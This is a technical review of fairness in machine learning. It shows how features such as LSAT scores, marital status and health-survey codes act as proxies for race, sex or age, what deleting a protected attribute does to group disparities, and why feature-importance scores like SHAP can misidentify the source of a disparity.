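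*Fair Normalizing Flows* also cites Wightman's study, but its model predicts admission, and one of its three features is the college the person applied to. Everyone in the 1991 file had already enrolled, so the paper must have used the later applications. *Privilege Scores* (2025) makes the opposite mistake, describing the 1991 file as data on "law school acceptance rates" although the file's outcome is passing the bar exam. The LSAT column is the quickest way to tell the files apart, because scores in the 1991 file run from 11 to 48 and the test had moved to a 120–180 scale by 2005.

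| | 1991 students | 2005–2007 applications |
|---|---|---|
| One row is | A student who enrolled | An application, so one person may have several rows |
| Usual outcome | Passing the bar exam, or law-school grades | Admission |
| Features | LSAT, undergraduate and law-school grades, family income, school tier | LSAT, undergraduate grades, college applied to, residency status |
| Rows in fairness papers | 20,798 to 22,407 | About 86,000 in *Fair Normalizing Flows* |

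### Test scores, grades and race

Nearly all the evidence on race concerns the 1991 students. *Privilege Scores* compares 1,343 Black students with the 21,064 others.

| | Black students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Average LSAT score (standard deviation) | 29.5 (5.8) | 37.2 (5.1) |
| Average undergraduate grade (standard deviation) | 2.89 (0.43) | 3.24 (0.39) |
| Passed the bar exam | 77.8% | 95.9% |

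These averages are enough for a rough attribute-prediction AUC. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the AUC of a single feature is

Φ(difference in averages / √(sum of the two squared standard deviations)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The LSAT gives Φ(7.78/7.74), or 0.84, and undergraduate grades give 0.72. If the two features were unrelated within each group, they would reach about 0.88 together.

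Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, trained a logistic regression on LSAT scores and undergraduate grades, but not race, to predict whether a student's first-year law-school grades would be above the median. On held-out test data, the model's score distinguished white from non-white students with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict, and 0.76 for passing the bar.

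That result, for predicting a student's race from two academic measures, is much higher than the 0.69 that Ceccon and colleagues got for race from eight COMPAS columns. It also exceeds the AUC of 0.79 that *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* reports for predicting bar passage from LSAT, grades, socioeconomic status, gender and race.

The score gap partly reflects admissions policy. American law schools at the time gave preference to Black applicants, so they admitted some with scores that would have led them to reject white applicants. The same policy could make school tier and LSAT score together a complex proxy for race, because a low score would be stronger evidence of race at a highly ranked school than at a school that admits many students with low scores. Coston's model leaves out tier, so it cannot show whether this happens.

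These studies give no comparable measurements for family income or residence. Le Quy and colleagues list family income in five brackets but do not break it down by race. Income probably reveals something about race, as it does in the American population generally, but it may add little to what the LSAT reveals. For the later applications, *Fair Normalizing Flows* reports that 18 per cent of applicants are from minorities, and gives admission rates of 21.6 per cent for minority applicants and 28.5 per cent for the rest. The paper's row for Adult repeats these two rates, apparently through a copying error, but they fit the overall law-school admission rate of 27.3 per cent. These figures do not show how well the LSAT, grades or choice of college predicts an applicant's race.

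### Why accuracy misleads when a group is small

Black students make up 6 per cent of the 22,407 students in *Privilege Scores*, so a rule that always guesses "not Black" is right 94 per cent of the time. A rule that guesses "Black" for every student with an LSAT score below 33 would find about 980 of the 1,343 Black students and wrongly flag about 4,280 others, based on the bell curves from the table above. Its accuracy is lower, at 79 per cent, but its *balanced accuracy*, which is one minus the balanced error rate, is 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the first rule.

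The most accurate rule for predicting race from the LSAT guesses "Black" only for scores below about 24. It correctly identifies about 250 Black students and wrongly flags about 110 others, raising accuracy from 94.0 per cent without using the LSAT to 94.6 per cent. Judged by accuracy alone, the LSAT would seem to reveal almost nothing about race, although its AUC is about 0.84.

Correlation also looks low when one group is small. The same averages imply a correlation of only 0.34 between LSAT score and being Black. This matters for methods that use proxies in place of a missing race column. *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (Zhao, Dai et al., 2022) proves that if a model's predictions are uncorrelated with a proxy, their correlation with the protected attribute is at most √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the attribute. With r = 0.34 the limit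 is 0.94, so making predictions uncorrelated with LSAT scores would barely limit their correlation with race.

The small share depends on the version of the file. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) uses a copy of the same size as *Privilege Scores* and reports that 6 per cent of the students are African American and 88.2 per cent white, so 11.8 per cent are non-white. Le Quy and colleagues count 16 per cent non-white in a smaller copy. Coston's copy has 7 per cent, because the processing lost many non-white students. The 6 per cent figure therefore covers only Black students, and an accuracy of 94 per cent means something different in each copy.

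Group size also affects Coston's main result, a formal test of whether the model predicts race better than it predicts academic success. The test works as follows:

1. Convert the model's score into a calibrated probability, separately for race, first-year grades, final grades and bar passage.
2. For each student, compute the log loss for each of the four, which is −ln of the probability assigned to what turned out to be true.
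3. Rank the four losses and check whether race tends to have a larger loss than the academic outcomes, as it should in a valid model.

Race had the smallest loss for 91 per cent of students, so the model failed the test. But a score with no information about race would probably give a similar result. It would give every student a 93 per cent chance of being white, so the loss for a white student would be −ln 0.93, or 0.07. First-year grades are split at the median, so the loss for an uninformative guess is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Calibration does not remove this difference. Coston also tested a model trained to hide race. The training cut the correlation between the model's predictions and race from 0.39 to 0.10, but the model still failed. The AUC of 0.89 is better evidence because it does not depend on group size.

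The bar exam outcome has the same problem. Le Quy and colleagues' model predicts bar passage with 91 per cent accuracy, but 89 per cent of students in their copy of the data pass, and the model's balanced accuracy is only 63 per cent.

### Health surveys

The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) interviews American households about their health, insurance and medical care. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) uses a version with 15,830 people. The outcome is "high" use of care, defined as a total of more than ten doctor's office, outpatient and emergency room visits, nights in hospital and home health visits. Only 36 per cent of the people are white, partly because MEPS oversamples some minority groups. Researchers who ignore the survey's weights therefore measure proxies in a mix of people unlike the country's.

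Ceccon and colleagues did not compute an attribute-prediction AUC for MEPS, as they did for Adult and COMPAS, but national statistics give a rough idea of how well single features predict group membership. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between the groups' rates. The insurance and poverty rates below are Census Bureau estimates for 2015. The blood-pressure rates are from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) for 2011 to 2014. "White" excludes Hispanic people.

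| Feature | First group | Second group | AUC from this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | Hispanic, 16.2% | White, 6.7% | 0.55 |
| Income below the poverty line | Black, 24.1% | White, 9.1% | 0.58 |
| High blood pressure | Black adults, 41.2% | White adults, 28.0% | 0.57 |
| High blood pressure | Aged 60 or over, 64.9% | Aged 18 to 39, 7.3% | 0.79 |

Each of these features is weak evidence of race, but a single common diagnosis is fairly strong evidence of age. Self-rated health also worsens with age, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, generally starts at 65. Region is another weak proxy for race, since more than half of Black Americans live in the South. Combining these features may predict race better, but the rates are not enough to estimate the improvement, because people without insurance often have low incomes too. Merging minority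 groups also weakens the signal. About 7.5 per cent of Asian Americans had no insurance in 2015, close to the white rate, so "non-white" is harder to predict from insurance than "Hispanic" is.

Some of the strongest proxies in MEPS come from the rules about who is asked each question. Interviewers ask whether a person is pregnant only if that person is a woman of childbearing age, and the file marks everyone else as "inapplicable". Either a yes or a no therefore identifies a woman, much as "wife" does in Adult. Questions about adult illnesses are "inapplicable" for children, so they separate children from adults. These codes still carry information about sex and age after a researcher deletes those two columns.

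*Fair Normalizing Flows* uses the Heritage Health data, a set of medical claims in which researchers usually compare patients above and below 60. It reports a statistical distance of 0.99 between the two groups, where 1 means that a classifier could tell them apart perfectly. But this is the distance between transformed records, and the method uses a separate encoder for each group, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the original claims reveal age.

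### Past use of care

Past use of care, such as doctor's visits, depends on access as well as illness, just as an arrest record depends on policing as well as offending. People without insurance, time off work or a nearby clinic make fewer visits than equally ill people who have them.

Suppose two people have the same illness and each needs twelve visits a year. One is insured and makes all twelve, so MEPS researchers classify that person's use of care as high. The other is uninsured, makes eight and falls into the low group. A model that predicts this label well will associate being uninsured with needing less care, and a health service that used it to decide who gets extra help would pass over the second person.

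A widely used American algorithm for selecting patients for extra help had a similar flaw. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it used predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need, and that it underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. The researchers estimated that correcting the flaw would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

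Diagnosis data have a milder form of the problem, since a person must see a doctor to be diagnosed. The NHANES figures for high blood pressure largely avoid it, because examiners measure blood pressure directly and can find undiagnosed cases. MEPS relies on what respondents report, so its diagnosis columns may understate illness most in the groups with the least access to care. This would change both the columns' relationship to race and what they predict.

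### Guessing race from a model's outputs

Studies of *attribute inference* test whether an outsider can infer someone's race or sex from a model's prediction about that person. Aalmoes and colleagues trained models without either attribute on four datasets, including MEPS. Their attacker never sees the person's features, but has the model's outputs for other people whose race or sex is known, and uses these to train a second model that guesses the attribute from the output. For MEPS, they used 12,664 people to train the target model, 2,532 to train the attack and 634 to test it.

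They measure success by balanced accuracy, for the reason the law-school example shows. About 90 per cent of the people in their census data are white, so an attack model that predicts "white" whenever the probability exceeds one half will label nearly everyone white. They instead choose a threshold that balances the errors in the two groups. *DIKAIOS* (2022), by the same three researchers, had already used this approach and found that an attack's success against models trained to be fair varied widely with the size of the protected group.

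An attacker who sees only a model's yes-or-no decisions can use them to guess each person's group, as in Feldman and colleagues' argument about the 80 per cent rule, with a balanced accuracy of one half plus half the demographic parity difference. Le Quy and colleagues' model of the bar exam predicts a pass 19 percentage points more often for white students than for non-white ones, so the attacker would reach about 60 per cent. Someone with the LSAT scores and undergraduate grades could do much better, since Coston's AUC of 0.89 corresponds to about 81 per cent if the predicted scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width. The two copies of the file differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 60 and 81 per cent.

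Predicting race from the features measures proxy capacity, while predicting it from the outputs measures how much information about race ends up in one model's decisions. If race is not an input, the outputs are calculated from the features alone, so the features must contain at least as much information about race as the outputs do. Coston's 0.89 is therefore a minimum for what the LSAT and grades reveal about race, though it does not prove proxy use.

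A model's features may reveal race even when its outputs do not. Le Quy and colleagues also trained a model on American hospital records of diabetes patients, and it made the same prediction for everyone, so an attacker could not learn a patient's sex from its predictions even if the records revealed it. Similarly, Coston's AUC of 0.50 for gender does not show that the features lack information about gender. If women in the file had higher grades than men but lower LSAT scores, the two differences could cancel out in the prediction, and a classifier trained to predict gender from grades and LSAT scores might still succeed.

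## What removing the protected attribute or its proxies does to disparity

Training a model without the protected attribute shifts part of the attribute's effect onto the columns that correlate with it. For a linear model, the size of this shift can be calculated exactly.

### How much of the group effect returns

Suppose an outcome y depends on a protected attribute s, which is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and on a feature x:

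y = b·s + c·x.

The number b is the direct group effect, the difference in outcome between two people who have the same x but belong to different groups. A model trained on both columns learns b and c. Without s, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average outcome among people with the same x:

E[y | x] = c·x + b·E[s | x],

where E[s | x] is the share of those people who belong to group 1. In the second term, x serves only as evidence of group membership.

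The gap between the groups' average predictions follows from three facts about covariance (Cov) and variance (Var):

1. The line that best predicts s from x has the slope Cov(x, s)/Var(x).
2. Because s is always 0 or 1, the groups' averages of x differ by D = Cov(x, s)/Var(s).
3. The average predicted s therefore differs between the groups by the product of these, Cov(x, s)²/(Var(x)·Var(s)). This is R², the share of the variation in s that x explains.

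The predicted gap is then

c·D + R²·b.

With s in the model, the disparity would be c·D + b, so R² is the share of the direct effect that remains after s is removed. The formula also holds for several features if R² measures how well they jointly predict s.

Suppose b = 2, c = 1, and two groups of equal size have averages of x that differ by 1, with a variance of 1 within each group. The variance of x over everyone is then 1.25, and both the variance of s and its covariance with x are 0.25, so R² is 0.25²/(1.25 × 0.25) = 0.2. Deleting s raises the coefficient on x from 1 to 1.4, and the predicted gap between the groups falls from 3 to 1.4. Of that remaining gap, 1 is the effect of x itself, and 0.4 is the fifth of the direct effect of s that x picks up as a proxy.

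If x follows a bell curve in each group, it predicts group membership with an AUC of 0.76. A feature can therefore predict a person's group fairly well and still restore only a fifth of the direct effect. For a categorical feature, R² equals the square of Cramér's V. In Adult, Cramér's V between relationship and sex is 0.65, so the relationship column alone would restore more, about 42 per cent of any direct effect of sex.

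Deleting s can also widen a gap. If b is −1 instead of 2, the direct effect exactly offsets the groups' difference in x, and the model with s predicts the same average for both groups. Without s, the coefficient on x falls to 0.8, so the predicted gap rises from 0 to 0.8.

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) found that the effect of omitting the protected attribute varied across four policy settings. Fairness improved somewhat in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, but a gap remained in both, and the student model became moderately less accurate for the people it ranked highest. Omitting the attribute changed nothing in a housing-safety model. In a model for mental-health support of jail inmates, removing race made the predictions slightly less fair on average. According to the paper, a model with access to the attribute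 can sometimes learn patterns that make it more accurate for the protected group.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

A direct group effect in the training data may be an error in the labels. In their relabelling experiment, Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced such errors by changing 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They then trained models without the protected attribute and tested them on unaltered data. Their main measure was the gap between groups in *true positive rate*, the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model identifies correctly.

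The table gives their averages over ten runs of a logistic regression, with the original labels and with every favourable label in the disadvantaged group changed. The second column gives a rough estimate of R², calculated from their attribute-prediction AUCs, assuming the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups.

| Dataset and attribute | Estimated R² | Gap, original → all changed | True positive rate, advantaged group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group |
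|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, marital status | 0.7 | 0.36 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.29 → 0.02 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.7 | 0.33 → 0.67 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.18 |
| Adult, sex | 0.5 | 0.08 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.05 |
| German Credit, age | 0.2 | 0.07 → 0.25 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.54 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.1 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.85 → 0.22 | 0.68 → 0.07 |
| Folktables, race | 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 0.83 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.66 |

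The change in the gap was statistically significant in the first four rows but not for COMPAS or Folktables. On Adult, introducing bias by changing a fifth of the labels was enough to raise the gap for sex from 0.08 to 0.21.

The derivation explains most of this pattern. Changing the labels gives the disadvantaged group a negative direct effect, and the features determine how much of it reaches the model. For yes-or-no labels, the best prediction from the features x becomes

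p(x)·(1 − f·q(x)),

where p(x) is the chance of a favourable outcome under the original labels and q(x) is the disadvantaged group's share of the people who have both the features x and that outcome. If the features identify the group perfectly, q(x) is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. With f = 1, members' predictions drop to zero and nobody else's change. Adult comes close to this, since the rate for women collapsed and the rate for men barely moved. The gap for marital status rose less than the gap for sex only because unmarried people started with a rate of 0.29 and had less far to fall.

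If the features carry no information about the group, q(x) is the same for everyone and all predictions shrink in proportion. Among the Black and white defendants in COMPAS, roughly three-fifths are Black, as are a little over half of those with no new arrest. Changing all the Black defendants' labels would therefore cut every prediction of "no new arrest" by about half, which pushes most people below the usual 0.5 cut-off. The actual result was close to this. Among defendants with no new arrest, the share the model correctly cleared fell from 85 to 22 per cent for white defendants and from 68 to 7 per cent for Black defendants.

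In COMPAS, the difference between the rates at which White and Black defendants were correctly cleared stayed steady, but the ratio between them worsened. White defendants were 1.25 times as likely as Black defendants to be correctly cleared before the change and about three times as likely after it, so the steady difference does not mean that the biased labels did little harm. With another type of model, a support vector classifier, the difference fell to zero because the model cleared nobody.

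The change on Folktables was small for a different reason. The disadvantaged group makes up only 11 per cent of the dataset and about a tenth of its employed people, so if the features revealed nothing about group membership, changing all the group's labels would lower everyone's predictions by only about 10 per cent. A larger group with equally weak proxies would probably have produced a result more like that on COMPAS. The Folktables gap also rose slightly but significantly with the support vector classifier, from 0.04 to 0.09.

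There are only six combinations of dataset and attribute, and they differ in much besides the strength of their proxies, so Ceccon and colleagues also varied the proxies within a dataset. They deleted the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, measured how well the remaining features predicted it, and repeated this until the prediction was no better than chance. At each step they trained models on increasingly biased labels. In both Adult and Folktables, the more proxies they removed, the more slowly the gap grew with label bias. This effect was larger in Adult, which had more proxies to remove. The experiment is better evidence than the comparison between datasets, but each deletion also removes information about the outcome, so part of the improvement may come from the model being weaker.

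In another experiment, Ceccon and colleagues removed people instead of columns, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data so that the model never saw its labels. When a fifth of the labels had been changed to add bias, the gap for marital status in Adult was 0.13 smaller than when the model trained on everyone. In the other datasets, the difference was within the noise. Without added label bias, leaving women out of Adult raised the gap for sex from 0.08 to 0.21.

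Injected bias is simpler than real bias. The researchers changed labels at random within a group, but real errors probably depend on the other columns too. For example, police may make more unjustified arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others, and a model could then learn the bias through neighbourhood even if it could not tell the groups apart. The test labels are "unbiased" only in that nobody altered them, so any errors already in the rearrest records remain in the test. Changing every label is also far more than one would expect in practice. The experiment shows how a model can pick up a known label bias through strong proxies, but it can't measure how much bias the original labels contain.

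### Deleting proxies or adjusting them

Removing a protected attribute's proxies along with the attribute lowers R², so less of the disparity returns. Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute from each of two datasets, without adding label bias. Removing marital status from Adult greatly reduced both the demographic parity difference and the gap in true positive rates. The removal had almost no effect in Folktables, as expected where the proxies are weak.

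Deleting variables reduces accuracy. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) notes that each deletion removes information useful for the prediction. In the linear example, deleting both s and x closes the gap completely, but the model then predicts the same value for everyone.

Sharma tried adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it, changing the schooling values in the California census data to hide who belonged to "some other race". A model called an adjuster calculates the correction to each person's schooling from their other features. Its training objective penalises both the size of the corrections and the largest share of the group found in any range of the adjusted values. A lower weight on the size penalty allows larger corrections and hides the group better. The adjuster needs people's race only during training.

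The table shows results for a small neural network, one of the two types of adjuster, and for adding random noise as a comparison. The group makes up 11.7 per cent of the file.

| Version of schooling | Largest group share in any range | AUC gain over deletion | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Random noise, moderate | 0.26 | 0.0011 | 11% |
| Random noise, strong | 0.20 | −0.0003 | none |
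| Adjusted, penalty weight 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Adjusted, penalty weight 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Adjusted, penalty weight 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.0052 | 51% |
| Deleted | 0.11 | 0 | 0% |

The adjusted versions kept between half and nine-tenths of the gain, far more than noise did at a similar level of concealment. The other adjuster, based on decision trees, gave similar results. In artificial data with much stronger proxies, adjustment brought every flagged feature below the test's threshold and kept 68 to 90 per cent of the gain where the feature predicted the outcome well. In the census test, though, schooling added only about 0.01 of AUC before adjustment, so there was little gain to keep.

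It is less clear that adjustment would narrow a gap between groups. Sharma measured how much schooling reveals about the protected attribute and how accurate the classifier is, but the gap depends on how well all the columns together predict the attribute (R²). Adjustment does not reduce what the columns jointly reveal, so by the formula a flexible enough classifier would recover the same share of any direct effect. A less flexible one might not, because it would have to learn to undo the adjustment. For complex proxies, Sharma suggests checking for disparate impact alongside the test.

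A more thorough approach transforms all the features so that nobody can tell the groups apart. This can create a new disparity when the groups' outcomes differ. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women would repay a loan, and a lender approves 20 of each as accurately as it can. All 10 women who would repay get a loan, but only 20 of the 30 men who would repay do. Approval rates are equal, but men who would repay are less likely to get a loan than women who would.

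*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), which argues that removing demographic information can create new bias, reports results that fit this account. In Adult, classifiers that guessed a person's group from an ordinary model's internal representation of that person scored 0.93. One method of hiding the group reduced this to between 0.56 and 0.58, but the highest AUC among people with the same outcome was still 0.85. With another method, that AUC was 0.56, but the overall score was about 0.62. In COMPAS, the first method only reduced the highest AUC among people with the same outcome from 0.65 to 0.63.

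### Keeping features that predict in their own right

In the linear example, the model trained without s has a coefficient of 1.4 on x. Of this, 1 is the effect of x within each group, and 0.4 arises because x acts as a proxy for s. Deleting x to remove the proxy effect would also remove the within-group effect.

Grabowicz and colleagues give an example of a feature that affects a model's predictions only because it correlates with race. A loan clerk sets interest rates by salary and, illegally, by race, but ignores zip code. If a lender trains a model on these decisions without the race column, the model gives zip code a weight in proportion to its correlation with race, and so redlines even though the clerk did not. Here the lender can delete zip code without losing any legitimate information.

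One way to keep a feature's own effect, without the effect it picks up as a proxy, is to train the model with the protected attribute and then remove the attribute's contribution. Grabowicz and colleagues do this by averaging each person's prediction over all values of the attribute, weighted by how common each value is. In the linear example, the full model predicts 2s + x. Averaging over s replaces 2s with its mean, 1, so the prediction becomes 1 + x for everyone and the coefficient on x stays at 1.

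| Model | Prediction | Predicted gap | Variation in the outcome explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses s and x | 2s + x | 3 | 100% |
| Deletes s | 0.8 + 1.4x | 1.4 | 75% |
| Trains with s, then averages over it | 1 + x | 1 | 69% |
| Deletes s and x | 1.5 | 0 | 0% |

The averaged model has a smaller gap than the model trained without s. It also explains slightly less of the recorded outcome, because the extra weight a proxy gains when s is omitted helps predict an outcome that depends on s. If b reflects past discrimination, a fair lender should want this loss.

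Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, reached a similar conclusion from linear regression. Leaving the attribute out biases the other coefficients. Žliobaitė therefore recommends including it in training, where it helps separate justifiable differences from those the analyst should remove, but excluding it from the final decision. Žliobaitė adds that lawyers insisted on removing it anyway. Sharma notes that the law is still unsettled on whether developers may use demographic data this way, even if the finished model never receives it.

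Grabowicz and colleagues tested their method with logistic regression on COMPAS, German Credit and Adult. In COMPAS they first strengthened the racial bias by removing 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended. In all three datasets, the averaged model did not use the protected attribute and relied on the two features most correlated with that attribute about as much as the full model did. Most competing methods produced a smaller demographic parity difference, but they either used the attribute directly or changed how much the model relied on the correlated features, and some were considerably less accurate.

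This method assumes that x is a fair input. If employers have paid one group less for the same skills, a model that keeps salary's full effect will pass that discrimination on. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest correcting the salary first, which requires knowing what it would have been without discrimination. The predicted gap of 1 in the example is fair only if the lender may act on the groups' difference in x, which can't be determined from the regression.

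### Finding proxies inside a linear model

Before deleting or adjusting anything, an analyst has to find the proxies that a model uses. Several features, each with only part of its weight, may form a stronger proxy than any one of them does. Yeom and colleagues search for such combinations in a linear model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. They define a *component* as any sum

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

where each α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of that feature's term to include. A component counts as a proxy if it passes thresholds on two measures:

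- **Association** is its squared correlation with the protected attribute.
- **Influence** is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

These correspond to proxy capacity and proxy use. Yeom and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, variance is the only measure of influence that meets three basic requirements, one of which is that only a component that never varies has zero influence. They recommend thresholds not much above 0.05 for either measure, since a squared correlation of 0.05 means a correlation of about 0.22.

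Their algorithm looks for the most influential component that reaches a given association. The exact problem can be hard to solve, so they also give an approximate version that overstates influence. The approximate version can flag a component that isn't a proxy, but if it finds no proxy, the model has none at those thresholds. Both versions took less than a second on their datasets.

In the model that imitates Chicago's Strategic Subject List, components with an association with race of at least 0.01 had an influence of up to 0.88. The maximum fell to 0.23 at an association of 0.02 and to 0.04 at an association of 0.04. In the Communities and Crime model, one component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied far more than the predictions did. Other terms in the model cancel most of this variation, so deleting some of them without retraining the model could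 make its predictions depend more on race.

The method also lets an analyst exempt a feature whose use is justified. A proxy is then excused if it would no longer be a proxy without that feature and if its association with the protected attribute is not much stronger than the feature's own. The second condition prevents an exempt feature from excusing a stronger proxy built around it. Yeom and colleagues considered gang membership a plausible cause of involvement in violent crime. When they exempted it in the Chicago model, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033.

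The search does not separate a feature's own weight from the weight it gained when the protected attribute was removed. In the linear example, it finds an association of 0.2 and an influence of 1 for both the model that predicts 0.8 + 1.4x and the one that predicts 1 + x. Both measures ignore scale, so the extra 0.4 that x picked up when s was deleted does not affect them. Detecting it requires refitting the model with s included and comparing the coefficients.

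## Why feature-importance rankings can point to the wrong source

Yeom and colleagues' search finds proxies only in linear models. For other kinds of model, analysts usually rank the columns by *feature importance*, a score that measures how much the model's output or accuracy depends on each column. Even if prior offences rank first and race ranks last, race may still contribute to the gap between groups, and prior offences may not be its cause.

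### How the scores work

*Permutation importance* is the loss in a model's accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled among the people in the dataset, without retraining the model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling by the error before it and call the result *model reliance*. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling did not change the error, and 1.05 means that it raised the error by 5 per cent.

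*SHAP values* divide a single prediction among the features. They use a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. With n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S keep this person's values and the rest take the values of randomly chosen people. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

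Suppose a model gives a score of 10 to graduates over 40 and 0 to everyone else. Half the population has a degree, half is over 40, and the two are unrelated, so the average score is 2.5. For a 50-year-old graduate, fixing the degree first raises the average to 5, and then fixing the age raises it to 10. In the opposite order, age adds 2.5 and the degree adds 5. Each feature's SHAP value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, 3.75, and together they account for the 7.5 points between this person's score and the average. To rank features, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values over many people.

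A ranking can seem to answer three questions at once, but each of them needs different evidence.

| Question | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which features does this model use? | Importance scores, computed from the model |
| Which features reveal a person's group? | A measure of proxy capacity, such as mutual information or the attribute-prediction AUC, computed from the data |
| What in the world produced the gap? | Knowledge of how people came to have these features and outcomes, such as how police make arrests |

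Importance scores address only which features the model uses, and even there they can mislead when features are correlated.

### Zero importance does not mean independence

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes checking demographic parity using the protected attribute's average absolute SHAP value. A value well above zero would indicate a violation. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) proved in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that a check of this kind works for a linear model whose features are all independent of one another. In that case, the protected attribute has a SHAP value of zero for everyone exactly when the predictions are independent of it. But a dataset with independent features has no proxies, so the check works only on datasets without them.

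The sex column's importance can fall to zero while the disparity between men and women barely changes. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict income on the Adult dataset, then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex. The retrained model's output did not depend on the sex column, whose importance fell to zero. Yet the two models predicted the same outcome for more than 98 per cent of the test cases, and the demographic parity difference between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The importance of marital status and relationship rose, and these are the two categorical columns in Adult that are most informative about sex.

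The gap was already close to the 0.20 gap between men and women in the recorded incomes. The original model reproduced that gap partly through the sex column, and the retrained model reproduced it without that column. An auditor who looked only at the importance of sex would have thought the retraining had worked.

Some versions of SHAP try to allow for correlation by filling in missing features from people who resemble the person whose prediction is being explained, instead of from people chosen at random. A feature that the model never uses can then get credit for what it reveals about the features that the model does use. Suppose a model's prediction is x, and the average of x differs by 1 between two groups of equal size. The ordinary version gives group membership a SHAP value of zero. The correlation-aware version gives it 0.25 for members of one group and −0.25 for members of the other,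 even though the model doesn't use it.

Even this version can assign zero to the protected attribute when the groups get different outcomes. In a counterexample from Mougan and colleagues, a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square. One group therefore has values of −2 and 2, and the other has −1 and 1. A model that outputs the feature averages zero in both groups, so both versions of SHAP assign zero to the protected attribute. But if a lender approved everyone with an output above 1.5, it would approve half of one group and nobody in the other.

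People can also manipulate importance scores to make a discriminatory model look fair, according to Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Several proxies can each rank low

When several columns carry the same information, a model may spread its weight over them, and each column then looks minor. Suppose a lender's file has a column for savings and four columns about the applicant's neighbourhood: average rent, house prices, school ratings and average income. For simplicity, let the four neighbourhood columns be exact copies of one another after rescaling, unrelated to savings, and let every column have a variance of 1. The model is

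score = savings + 0.5 × (rent + prices + schools + income),

and its predictions are correct on average. Two ethnic groups of equal size have the same average savings, but their neighbourhood values differ by 1 on average.

| Feature | Increase in squared error when shuffled | Average absolute SHAP value | Contribution to the gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each neighbourhood column | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
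| All four neighbourhood columns together | 8 | 1.6 | 2 |

Both methods rank savings first, but the whole gap comes from the four columns below it. If the analyst shuffles those four as a block, they are four times as important as savings, but the analyst must first realise that they belong together. That is easy in this example but not in Communities and Crime, where Yeom and colleagues found a proxy made of 58 columns.

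Another common way to measure importance, deleting a column and retraining the model, is even more misleading. When any one neighbourhood column is deleted, the retrained model puts more weight on the other three and its error stays the same, so each column seems useless.

Shuffling also creates combinations of features that rarely occur in real data. If an analyst shuffles Adult's relationship column, about 6,500 women are labeled as husbands, compared with one in the original file. The model had almost no such examples to learn from, so part of the measured importance reflects arbitrary predictions about them.

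Fisher and colleagues describe a remedy that shuffles a feature only among people with the same values of the other features. This avoids impossible combinations of values and measures how much the model depends on information that only this feature provides. In their example, a model predicts promotion from age and wealth, which tend to rise together, and conditional shuffling would show how much the model relies on the information that wealth adds beyond age. But this makes the problem of shared proxies worse. In the lending example, all four neighbourhood columns would have an importance of exactly zero, because each contains no information that the others lack.

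### Importance for accuracy is not importance for disparity

A feature can strongly affect a model's predictions without separating the groups. In a linear model, a feature's average absolute SHAP value depends on the size of its coefficient and how widely the feature varies among everyone. Its contribution to the gap between the groups' average predictions is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages for that feature. That difference may be zero, as it was for savings.

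Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, trained a neural network on the Adult dataset. Education had the highest average SHAP value, at 0.891, followed by age and marital status at about 0.69 each. But knowing a person's education removes only about 1 per cent of the uncertainty about their sex, while knowing their marital status removes 18 per cent. A gap between men and women in this network's predictions is therefore much more likely to come from marital status than from education, even though education ranks higher.

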